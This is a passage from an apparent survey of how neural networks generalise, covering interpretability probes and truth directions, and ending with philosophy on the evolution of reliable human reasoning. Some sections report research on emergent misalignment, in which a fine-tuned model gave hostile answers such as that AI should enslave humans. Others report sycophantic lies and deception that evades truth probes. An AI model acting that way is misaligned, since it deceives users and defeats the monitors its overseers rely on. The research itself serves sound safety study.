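In the random-label experiment, changing only the data reduced test accuracy to chance. In his thesis, Mingard found a similar dependence on structure in a simplified Boolean network, which could learn functions with short logical expressions but not those that need long ones. Structure in the data is therefore necessary for generalisation, but not sufficient. SGD and guess-and-check gave very different results on the same 16 digits, and the random-choice learner in the Boolean experiments failed even on simple targets.

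Wang and Roberts enlarged CIFAR10 tenfold by adding cropped and mirrored copies of its photographs, in effect training the network to ignore these changes when assigning labels. For VGG19, a convolutional network, this raised accuracy by 11.0 percentage points at a learning rate of 0.1 and by 10.5 points at 3.2. The copies also fill gaps between training images, so the result is also consistent with direct fit.

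| Intervention | Result | View it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling infinitely wide networks instead of SGD, 10,000 digits | Error 1.61% instead of 1.88%, mostly the same functions | Architecture |
| Guess and check instead of SGD, 16 digits | Accuracy 82.8% instead of 96.3% | Architecture for most of the gain over guessing, training for the rest |
| More neurons per layer, few images | SGD improves, guess and check does not | Training |
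| More layers, few images | Guess and check gets worse, SGD gets worse or stays level | Architecture |
| Learning rate 3.2 instead of 0.1, VGG19 on CIFAR10 | Accuracy rises from 67.1% to 73.6% | Training |
| Cropped and mirrored copies added, VGG19 at learning rate 0.1 | Accuracy rises from 67.1% to 78.1% | Data, or direct fit |
| ResNet20 instead of VGG19, same enlarged data and learning rate | Accuracy rises from 78.1% to 83.7% | Architecture |
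| Random labels instead of true ones, CIFAR10 | Accuracy falls to chance | Data |

The sizes of these gains can't be used to rank architecture, training and data, because each gain depends on how much the researchers changed that ingredient. The ingredients also interact, as when depth helps guess and check because the target has low rank. For small image and Boolean tasks, the evidence indicates that the data must contain a regularity, the architecture makes functions that capture it far more common than they would be by chance, and training can improve considerably on a typical network that fits the training data. The claim that gradient descent contributes almost nothing is best supported for very wide networks with plenty of data.

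### Why language models may differ

Nobody can run guess and check on a large language model, since the method is already difficult to run with a few dozen images. The volume hypothesis also concerns weights that fit the training data perfectly, and a language model cannot predict every next word correctly. One could instead consider all weights whose loss is below some threshold, but the experiments with 16 digits do not show how those weights would behave.

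The Gaussian-process comparison leaves out feature learning, such as the formation of induction heads in language models. In a thesis, Mingard found that SGD approximates random sampling in wide networks, but that the approximation breaks down when networks learn features. Training could therefore matter more in language models than the MNIST result suggests. The learning-rate experiments do not settle this, because Wang and Roberts computed every step from the whole training set, while developers train language models on small batches.

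Nearly all these experiments also measure accuracy on new samples from the training distribution. They compare only outputs, and networks that compute the same function could have different representations, as with the two skull networks.

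## Whether the structure that probes find is used on new inputs

Researchers also look at a network's activations, because comparing outputs cannot show how the network represents its inputs. The weakest claim they make is that a probe can decode some property from the activations, such as whether a sentence is true. A stronger claim is that the network uses this information to produce its output, and testing it requires an intervention. The strongest is that the direction the probe finds represents the same property on unfamiliar inputs. To test that, researchers have to find the direction on one kind of input and then run both the probe and the intervention on another.

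*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and it must be possible to make the pattern misrepresent the property, as when an intervention makes the network mistake a red circle for a square. A network could meet all three conditions on red objects and fail them on blue ones, so transfer to new inputs has to be tested separately.

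### What a successful probe shows

A probe is itself a learner, so its accuracy may reflect what it has learned from its own training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They trained probes to read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random. If "cat" got the tag for adverbs, it kept that tag in every sentence. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

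| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the probe with 1,000 neurons can memorise arbitrary tags almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to identify, which helps a probe that memorises.

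*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the underlying assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on the control task. Activations that identify words well also make the random tags easier to learn. The paper's own probe scored 74% on the control task, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but another of the paper's tests indicated the opposite.

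A control also rules out only the shortcut it was designed for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning would lead a model to the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from earlier positions did so more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. For the control, the researchers shuffled labels only among activations from the same position.

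The performance measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5, and getting every comparison backwards scores 0. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, so they were detecting more than position.

Another control is to test the probes on an untrained network. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of probe to separate true from false statements about animals. On the open language model Llama-3.1-8B, all four reached an AUROC of 1.0. On the same architecture with random weights, they scored between 0.50 and 0.58. The probes could not have created the separation by themselves, so it must come from the model's training.

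### Maps and dates

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama-2 models news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and works of art. They trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of the places and the dates of the rest. In the largest model, the probes reached an R² of about 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for historical figures' years of death. More flexible probes did little better, so linear probes could recover most of the accessible information.

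An R² can look high because the probe is powerful. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), an earlier study of geography in language models, compared each probe with one trained on shuffled coordinates. It used the measure

1 − (error on the real task) / (error on the control task)

If the real probe misses by 500 km on average and the control probe misses by 2,000 km, the score is 0.75. A score of zero means the real coordinates were no easier to learn than random ones.

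Splitting places randomly into training and test sets makes for an easy test, because most test places have neighbours in the training set. Gurnee and Tegmark also left whole countries or states out of the training set. Accuracy fell but stayed above chance. The probes tended to put the missing regions in the right direction relative to other places, but not at the right coordinates. So the direction that encodes latitude seems to carry over to new regions only roughly.

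This evidence could also have a more modest explanation, because Karkada and colleagues showed that the statistics of which words occur near each other are enough to produce map-like arrangements. A language model might therefore have a map in its activations without using it. Showing that the model uses the map would require shifting a city's representation northwards and checking that the model's answers about distance, climate and neighbouring cities change to match.

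### The Othello board

Othello suits such a test because its rules determine exactly how the legal moves change when one square changes. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on the moves of 20 million random games. About 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal. They also trained a network on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. In a test that included games with the fourth, only 0.02% of its predictions were illegal, so it could not have been looking up memorised games.

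A probe with a hidden layer classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Linear probes had an error rate of about 20%, and the researchers concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

To test whether the network used its representation of the board, they changed the activations until the probe decoded a different disc on one square, then ran the remaining layers. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Without the intervention, the predictions still fitted the old board and contained 2.68 errors on average. The intervention reduced the average to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can produce, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

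The result for impossible boards is unusually good evidence that the network uses the structure on new inputs, because no sequence of moves in the training data could have produced those boards. But each board differed from a possible one by a single disc. Heuristics that check short lines of squares could probably handle such a change, so the experiment does not show that the network applies one general rule.

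Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg then found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the model represented the board linearly after all. In the later layers, linear probes predicted with more than 99% accuracy whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Disc | Black to move | White to move |
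|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | yours |
| White | yours | mine |

Coding discs as "mine" or "yours" suits the task because the rules are the same for both players. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour, with black as +1, is the product m·t. If the activations have one direction for m and another for t, a linear probe can read either, but no weighted sum of the two equals their product. The difference in activations between a black and a white disc points one way on Black's turns and the opposite way on White's, which gives an abstraction score of −1. A linear probe for colour trained only on Black's turns would therefore be wrong on White's.

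Moving the activations along the "mine" and "yours" directions changed the predicted moves about as reliably as the earlier, more complicated intervention. The first linear probes therefore failed because of the property the researchers chose to look for. A failed probe is weak evidence that a network lacks some structure, because the network may organise the same information around a different variable.

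Othello networks score poorly on the inductive bias probe of Vafa and colleagues, but this need not conflict with the intervention results. The probe tests how a network learns a new task, while the interventions show what it uses to predict moves.

### Features shared across languages

Researchers could list Othello's variables in advance, but nobody has such a list for a large language model. One way to look for the model's variables is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few vectors from a very large collection. Researchers call these vectors features and label each one by the inputs that activate it.

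In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Adly Templeton, Tom Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2024) found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It was active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages, and also for photographs, although the autoencoder had learned only from activations on text. When the team fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

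Circuit tracing estimates which features influence which others on a particular prompt. Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages. These activated features for largeness, while separate features for the language of the prompt determined the language of the answer.

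Interventions supported this account. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a word like "little" in each language. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", it gave a word for "cold". The proportion of features shared between languages was also more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

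The method works on an approximation of the model, and the team said that it gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model had also been trained on plenty of text in all three languages, so the experiment shows that training produced shared parts and that the model uses them. It does not show that those parts would work in an unfamiliar setting.

### Truth directions on new topics and negations

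Researchers have tested transfer most thoroughly for truth. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on simple statements that were clearly true or false. In the two larger Llama-2 models, probes trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their opposites were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. Probes generally transferred better in larger models.

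Such a probe might only detect how probable a sentence is. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained other probes on text that was neither true nor false but had likely or unlikely endings. These probes did worse than chance on some statements for which truth and probability are negatively correlated, so probability alone cannot explain the results.

Negation exposes a similar problem:

| Sentence | True? | City and country associated? |
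|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Australia | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes |
| Paris is not in Australia | yes | no |

A probe trained on the first two sentences could be detecting truth or only association. If it detects association, it will get both negated sentences wrong.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found this pattern in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on plain statements about cities were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones. The same kind of probe transferred well in the middle layers.

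Poulis and colleagues explain the change with two directions, one that reverses when a sentence contains "not" and one that stays the same. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the stable one for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the stable direction accounted for more. A probe can therefore score almost perfectly on its own test set many layers before the model has computed anything like truth.

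Bao and colleagues tested transfer to negations on six topics in several models, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as success. Transfer succeeded on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model. They conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. That is plausible, but 0.5 is chance level, which makes it a very low threshold. They also examined only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. Some of the failures may therefore come from the choice of layer.

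### Harder statements and altered wording

Probes transfer poorly when a statement takes several steps to check. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. Probes trained on these statements reached an AUROC of 0.82, but probes trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on the five-city lists. Similarly, probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

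A change of topic mattered less, as probes trained on sums with one operation reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts about cities. The number of steps seems to limit transfer more than the topic does, although longer statements also differ in other ways. The study covered models with two to nine billion weights, and probes might transfer to statements with more steps in larger models.

The prompt also affects the probes. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the probes for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the original ones. Probes that point in very different directions can still give mostly the same answers, so the angle alone doesn't show that the representation changed completely. For example, two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine similarity of −0.8. But if the activations have a variance of 100 along the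 first coordinate and 1 along the second, both probes depend mostly on the first coordinate and usually agree.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, correct for this by weighting the comparison by the covariance Σ of the test activations:

wₐᵀΣw_b / √(wₐᵀΣwₐ · w_bᵀΣw_b)

In the example, this gives 91/109, or 0.83. Across pairs of datasets, the corrected similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Changing the coordinates of the activation space doesn't affect it, so it avoids the problem that Yao and colleagues raise about comparing probes by their angles. In the prompt experiment, accuracy is a better guide than the angles. The probes for simple facts transferred badly in some layers, so the change was real, but less drastic than they suggest.

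A probe can fail on new inputs even when the model still represents the information, because the direction that encodes it may have changed. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* by altering true and false statements and training new probes on the altered versions. They added typos, translated the statements into French and Spanish, negated them, or changed the word order to something like "Much to learn, you still have." True and false statements became harder to separate as the text became less probable for the model, in all four model families and on all four datasets.

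As a baseline, Haller and colleagues asked the model whether each statement was true and measured the probability it gave to "true". On one dataset, this baseline worked about as well as the probes on the original statements but got worse faster as the text became less familiar. The probes recovered something that was absent from the model's answers, but they were not robust either.

Haller and colleagues conclude that language models have shallow knowledge. That conclusion depends partly on how the questions were altered. A typo in a city's name can remove information that any reader would need, so some loss is unavoidable. Translation is a fairer test if the translations are accurate. The loss also appeared on questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form, so missing knowledge cannot explain all of it.

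### Truth, lies and interventions

Ying and colleagues looked at a wider range of statements in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the others. They failed on sycophantic lies (AUROC about 0.55), in which the model changed its answer to agree with the user. They also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement contradicted what the user expected.

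A probe trained on every kind of lie at once worked on all of them, which shows that a general direction exists for these datasets. The probe had seen examples of each kind, so this result leaves open whether the direction would work on a new one. Ying and colleagues warn that new forms of deception may evade broadly trained probes.

Later training also affected transfer. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies in the 70-billion-weight Llama model with an AUROC of 0.74 before the training that turns a language model into a chat assistant, and 0.62 afterwards. A direction may therefore lose its meaning when developers train a model further, even if the inputs stay the same.

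Marks and Tegmark tested whether the model uses the directions that probes find, as well as whether those directions transfer. They took directions found on one kind of statement, added them to the activations for false statements about Spanish words, and checked whether the model labelled the statements true. They scored each intervention by how far it moved the model's answers from their usual level for false statements (0) to their usual level for true ones (1). They also tried the reverse, subtracting the directions from the activations for true statements.

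| Source of the direction | Method | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

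Logistic regression finds the weights that best separate true statements from false ones, whereas subtracting the average representation of the false statements from that of the true ones gives a concept direction. In the 13-billion-weight model, the two methods classified statements with similar accuracy, but intervening with their results had very different effects. This is the same distinction between probes and concept directions as in the tilted toy layer.

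The directions found on cities clearly affected the model's answers on a new topic. It is harder to say that truth was responsible, because a direction from text that is neither true nor false (last row) also had a substantial effect, and truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish statements. Intervening on negated statements, where truth and probability are less closely correlated, would better separate their effects.

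Ying and colleagues found that the truth direction that transfers most widely may not be the one a model uses. They added truth directions to the activations of an eight-billion-weight model while it answered 1,024 questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log-odds of the right answer over a wrong one by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered them by 0.07. These effects are small, since a rise of 0.05 multiplies the odds by only about 1.05. The questions were also purely factual, whereas the general direction came partly from sycophantic lies. Still, a probe's good transfer does not by itself show that the model relies on the same general direction.

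### When shared structure spreads unwanted traits

If a model uses the same direction in many contexts, changing it in one context should affect the others. Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) came across an example in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did this in about 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions, while the original model never did.

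Fine-tuning did not have this effect when the code was secure, or when the user had asked for the same insecure code for a security class. The code itself therefore cannot be the cause, and the effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause of the misalignment by using a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. One feature that became more active was normally associated with quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced harmful answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned model reduced them. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the original behaviour.

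In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning on different harmful datasets changes a model in the same way. They extracted a direction from one fine-tuned version of an open model. Removing it from versions trained on other data, such as bad medical advice or risky financial advice, also greatly reduced their harmful answers. This is a stronger result than successful decoding, because removing a direction found in one model changed the behaviour of another.

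The same group, in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), asked why training does not teach only the narrow behaviour. To train a model to give bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. The general solution fitted the training data better for a given size of weight change. This resembles the efficiency argument of Varma and colleagues about grokking, except that here the more efficient general solution is unwelcome. A shared direction lets a model extend what it has learned to new cases, which can include behaviour the developers did not intend it to extend.

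### A decisive experiment

Most studies of transfer use fully trained language models, whose training data include negations, translations and lies, so an input that is new to the probe may not be new to the model. A decisive experiment would have to control what data the model is trained on.

Researchers could invent a country with a thousand towns and train a language model from scratch on text about it. The text would mention journey times, neighbouring towns and local weather, all consistent with one map. It would leave out every sentence that links northern towns to southern ones, and every question about compass directions. The researchers would estimate the vector that moves a town 100 km east, using only northern towns. They would then fix the vector, the layer and the strength of the intervention, and add the vector to the representations of southern towns. If the model uses one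 map, its answers about journey times, neighbours and weather should all change to match the town's new position on the map. Its answers to compass questions about southern towns should also change, after a little training on compass questions about northern towns.

The plan would also need to specify which mathematical object it tests. Yao and colleagues criticise a study of how models refuse requests for using the same list of numbers as a vector to add and, after rescaling, as a direction to delete. Both interventions worked, but they test different claims. In this plan, the researchers would need a difference between averages for the intervention and a separate probe for decoding.

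The experiment would need several comparisons. A random vector of the same length would show how much any disturbance of that size changes the answers. A vector computed from word co-occurrences alone would show whether the trained network adds anything to those statistics. A second model, trained on text with the same towns and sentence types but randomly assigned journey times and neighbours, would serve as a control task for the whole network. The researchers would repeat the whole experiment with networks trained from several random starting points.

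If the model has a general map, one vector should work for every type of question and in both halves of the country. If it has a collection of heuristics, each type of question should need its own vector, and the vectors should fail for places that the training text rarely mentions. If the vector works for familiar questions but not for the compass questions, the model would have a map but not use it to answer new types of questions.

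## Whether natural selection explains why human reasoning is reliable

People, like trained networks, often succeed on problems unlike those that shaped them. Natural selection formed the human brain while our ancestors hunted, gathered food and avoided predators, yet people now prove theorems about prime numbers and predict the behaviour of electrons. Philosophers have examined this puzzle most closely for logic, which applies to every subject and seems not to be learned by observation.

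### The reliability challenge

The puzzle about logic grew out of one about mathematics. According to mathematical Platonism, numbers are abstract objects that exist independently of us. Abstract objects have no effect on anyone's brain, so it is hard to explain why mathematicians' beliefs about them are mostly true, except as an enormous coincidence. Philosophers call this the Benacerraf-Field problem. Paul Benacerraf raised an early version in 1973, and Hartry Field later turned it into an argument against Platonism.

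The philosopher Joshua Schechter, in *Could Evolution Explain Our Reliability about Logic?*, argues that logic faces a reliability challenge, which is to explain why people, after reflection and discussion, are mostly right about which statements are logically true and which are logically false. Logic faces this challenge even though it has no obvious objects of its own, since "every walrus is a walrus" is about walruses. People's reliability is puzzling because logic is objective. Its truths do not depend on what anyone thinks or says, and at most a few of the possible ways of reasoning are correct. Arthur Conan Doyle could be right about Sherlock Holmes because he made the stories up, and people can be right about the furniture in a room because they see it, but logic seems to be neither invented nor seen.

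The challenge allows people to trust their reasoning before they can explain why it is reliable. But a view of the world is worse if it treats such a striking match as an accident. If no explanation were possible, we would have reason to doubt that logic is objective, that we are reliable about it, or that our scientific picture of the world is right. *The Reliability Challenge and the Epistemology of Logic* (2010), an earlier paper by the same philosopher, argues that neither a faculty of rational insight nor the nature of concept possession can supply the explanation, according to its abstract. Natural selection is another candidate.

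### How the mechanism works and how we came to have it

People can work out logical truths by reasoning from no premises. To check "if A and (if A then B), then B", they suppose that A and "if A then B" are both true. B then follows, so the whole statement is true whatever A and B are. So people are reliable about logic because they use reliable rules of deduction, such as modus ponens, which lets them infer q from p and "if p then q".

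Schechter asks two questions about these rules. The operational question is how our deductive mechanism works such that it is reliable. It is easy to answer, because the mechanism follows rules that can never lead from truths to a falsehood and needs no special contact with logical facts. The core of the challenge is the etiological question of how humans came to have a reliable mechanism.

The evolutionary answer starts from cases like this. An animal believes that a predator is in one of two groves, then learns that it is not in the far grove. The animal benefits from concluding that the predator is in the near one. If the tendency to reason this way is heritable and helps animals survive, it will spread.

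Explaining why people use their particular rules of inference would not be enough to explain why they reason well. Suppose an ancient priest had drawn some rules from a hat and made everyone follow them, and the rules happened to be valid. The priest's decree would explain why people use those rules, and valid rules could not have been invalid, but people would still reason well only by luck. In the evolutionary account, by contrast, the rules spread because they gave true conclusions.

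Field objects that selection for the correct logic, whichever that is, does not really differ from selection for a particular logic that happens to be correct. Logic could not have been otherwise, so it is hard to ask what would have evolved if it had been. But the evolutionary explanation only has to compare creatures that use different rules of inference in the same world. A creature that rules out one grove and then infers that the predator is there will tend to leave fewer descendants than one that infers correctly.

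Selection also explains facts about populations better than facts about individuals. If someone rolls thousands of sets of five dice, each set a different colour, and keeps only the sets that show five sixes, the sorting explains why every remaining set shows sixes, but the blue set came up sixes by chance. Similarly, selection explains why humans generally reason well, but a particular person's reliability depends on mutation and heredity. Schechter thinks only the general fact needs explaining, but is unsure about one's own case, since few people are content to think of their own reliability as a fluke.

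### What an animal gains from deduction

Deduction may seem useless for survival because it yields no new information. In the predator example, the two premises already rule out every possibility except the near grove, so the conclusion rules out nothing more.

Schechter replies that deduction puts information into a form that can guide action. Someone looking for a glass of water may know that it is either here or over there, and that it is not here. They have no motive to walk over there until they put the two facts together. Creatures often learn such facts at different times and from different sources, so a creature that could not combine them would waste much of what it knew.

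Logical concepts such as "or" are useful for a similar reason. A thirsty person should drink from a glass if they believe it contains water, keep looking if they believe it contains vodka, and examine it more closely if they believe it contains water or vodka. A creature could manage without a general "or" by having special concepts such as "blue-or-green", but it would need 4,950 of them just to cover every pair of 100 simple concepts.

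This reply works well for short inferences that bear on what to do next, but it leaves out how a reasoner finds them among the useless ones. For example, "the predator is in the near grove" entails "the predator is in the near grove or the moon is made of cheese" and infinitely many other useless conclusions. Valid rules help a creature only if it can also choose which conclusions to draw, and selection for valid rules does not explain that ability.

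### Usefulness and truth

Natural selection favours useful mechanisms, which may not be reliable. The philosopher Stephen Stich points out that evolution does not always produce the best mechanism for a task, and that the best mechanism is not always the most accurate. A more accurate one may take too much time or energy, and avoiding one kind of mistake may matter much more than avoiding another.

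Suppose that fleeing from a rustle in the bushes reduces an animal's fitness by 1 unit, and that staying when a predator is there reduces it by 1,000. Fleeing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator is above 0.1%. If predators cause one rustle in a hundred, the animal should flee every time, even though 99 in 100 of its alarms will be false. Psychologists call this kind of reasoning about the consequences of errors "error management theory".

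However, biased behaviour can come from accurate beliefs. Boudry, Vlerick and McKay (2014), in *Can evolution get us off the hook?*, give the example of drivers who fasten their seatbelts without believing that they will crash. The animal in the bushes could likewise believe that there is a 1% chance of a predator and flee anyway. Error management therefore makes clearer predictions about what animals will do than about what they will believe.

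Schechter accepts both of Stich's points but thinks they matter less for deduction. A general-purpose method of reasoning has no consistent reason to prefer one kind of mistake to the other. It is also slow, and its results affect behaviour only indirectly, as we would expect if it evolved for situations where accuracy matters more than speed. Long-term planning is a likely example, since it combines information from many sources, has high stakes, and usually does not require an immediate decision.

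Small error rates also compound in planning. If each step of a plan depends on an inference that is right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all ten inferences in a ten-step plan will be right only about 60% of the time. If each inference is right 99.9% of the time, all ten will be right 99% of the time. For this reason, selection could plausibly favour rules that are much better than adequate, although nobody knows how often our ancestors made plans this long. Schechter claims only to show that an evolutionary explanation is possible, and says that working it out in detail would take a lot of empirical work.

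### Why rules for predators would work on everything

Our ancestors gained nothing from reasoning correctly about algebraic geometry or the geology of Mars, and they had little use for very complicated statements. Natural selection therefore seems to explain only why humans are reliable at simple reasoning about food, danger and mating.

The necessity of logical rules is a further problem for the evolutionary explanation. Modus ponens preserves truth in every possible world, but an animal's survival depends only on what happens in the actual one. It is hard to see how selection could favour a rule because it preserves truth in the others.

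Schechter answers both objections in the same way. Selection favoured rules that preserve truth in a limited range of actual cases and that take little memory and processing to store and use. The rules that take the least happen to work everywhere. A brain would have to add a condition about subject matter, and check it each time, to confine the predator inference to predators. Generality and necessity are therefore by-products, which biologists call spandrels, a term Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin took from architecture.

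If good reasoning is a by-product of selection, its reliability may still be an accident. If it were a side effect of large ears, for example, its reliability would be as mysterious as before. But reasoning that preserves truth about predators is closely related to reasoning that preserves truth in general, so the explanation does depend on truth. The argument resembles the circuit-efficiency account of grokking, in which the general method is also the more efficient one.

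The simplicity of valid rules cannot fully explain why human reasoning is reliable. "From q and 'if p then q', infer p" is as short as modus ponens, but it is invalid. If it rained, the grass is wet, but wet grass does not prove that it rained, because someone may have used a sprinkler. Selection would have to remove this rule because it gives bad results, but its results are often good, since rain is a common cause of wet grass. Many people accept the invalid inference when psychologists test them. The explanation from simplicity also assumes that the brain stores rules in a general form. If it has separate machinery for separate subjects, a general rule might take more resources.

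### The selection task

Some psychologists think the brain does have such separate machinery. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, in *Reasoning and Natural Selection* (1991), argue that evolution produced many specialised ways of reasoning because different problems have different best solutions. Vervet monkeys, for example, have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. A monkey should climb a tree to escape a leopard, but look up or dive into the bushes to escape an eagle, so a single general alarm would be less useful.

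Their main evidence comes from the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised to see whether people test a rule by looking for cases that would break it. Participants see four cards, each with information on both sides, and must say which to turn over to find any violations of a rule "if P then Q". Only P without Q breaks the rule, so the right choice is always the P card and the not-Q card.

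| Rule | Visible sides of the cards | Logically correct choice | Typical choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a person has a D rating, their documents must have code 3 | D, F, 3, 7 | D and 7 | D alone, or D and 3 |
| If a person is drinking beer, they must be over 20 | beer, coke, 25 years, 16 years | beer and 16 years | beer and 16 years |
| If you pay the cost, then you take the benefit | benefit taken, benefit not taken, cost paid, cost not paid | cost paid and benefit not taken | benefit taken and cost not paid |

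Fewer than 25% of students chose correctly for the rule about documents, but about 75% did for the rule about beer. Familiarity does not explain the difference. Usually fewer than half of participants answered correctly when a familiar rule merely described something, such as "if a person goes to Boston, then he takes the subway". People did well on unfamiliar rules that described an exchange of benefits for costs.

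Cosmides and Tooby conclude that people have a specialised mechanism for detecting cheats. In mathematical models, cooperation can evolve only if individuals can spot those who take benefits without returning them. The last row of the table supports their conclusion most strongly, because looking for cheats there leads away from the logical answer. Suppose the rule is "if you wash up, then you get dessert". The rule as stated is broken if someone washes up and gets no dessert, but participants typically look for someone who ate dessert without washing up.

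General logical reasoning could also explain this result. A parent who says "if you wash up, then you get dessert" usually also means that there will be no dessert otherwise. If participants understand the rule that way, they are searching logically for violations of it. Cosmides and Tooby could reply that people need specialised knowledge of exchanges to supply the extra meaning. That would show that people interpret rules in a specialised way, but they could still use a general ability to reason about the rules afterwards.

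The two sides also disagree about what reasoning errors show. Cosmides and Tooby infer from them that people have no reasoning procedures that work regardless of content. Schechter attributes most of them to performance, with people having valid rules but misapplying them under the conditions of the experiment. The evidence on modus ponens is mixed, since people are good at recognising it as valid, even with unfamiliar content, but often fail to use it when they have to draw a conclusion themselves.

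Some psychologists defend human rationality by arguing that people's errors come from shortcuts that worked well in ancestral environments. Boudry and colleagues object that this gives the reasoner credit for evolution's design. Someone who uses a good shortcut where it does not work has still made a mistake. Applied to the reliability challenge, their objection implies that showing that a shortcut is adaptive does not explain why anyone's beliefs are true.

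### Reasoning as argument

People do much better on the selection task when they discuss it. Wald and Smith, in *Collectivized Intellectualism*, compare success rates of about 20% for people working alone with 75% for groups in a 1998 study by Moshman and Geil. The study used the usual abstract kind of rule, so no one could have solved the task by looking for cheats.

The psychologist Hugo Mercier and the anthropologist Dan Sperber take results like this as evidence that reasoning evolved for communication. On their argumentative theory, its function is to persuade others and to judge their arguments. This would explain why people so readily find support for what they already believe. The habit is a defect in a lone thinker, but in a debate each side can look for its best arguments and leave the objections to its opponents.

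The group result is less surprising than it looks, because if one person in five can solve the problem alone, a random group of five has a 67% chance of including someone who can (1 − 0.8⁵). The other members then only need to recognise the right answer when they hear it. That still takes some general ability to tell good arguments from bad ones, which most members evidently have but seldom use unprompted.

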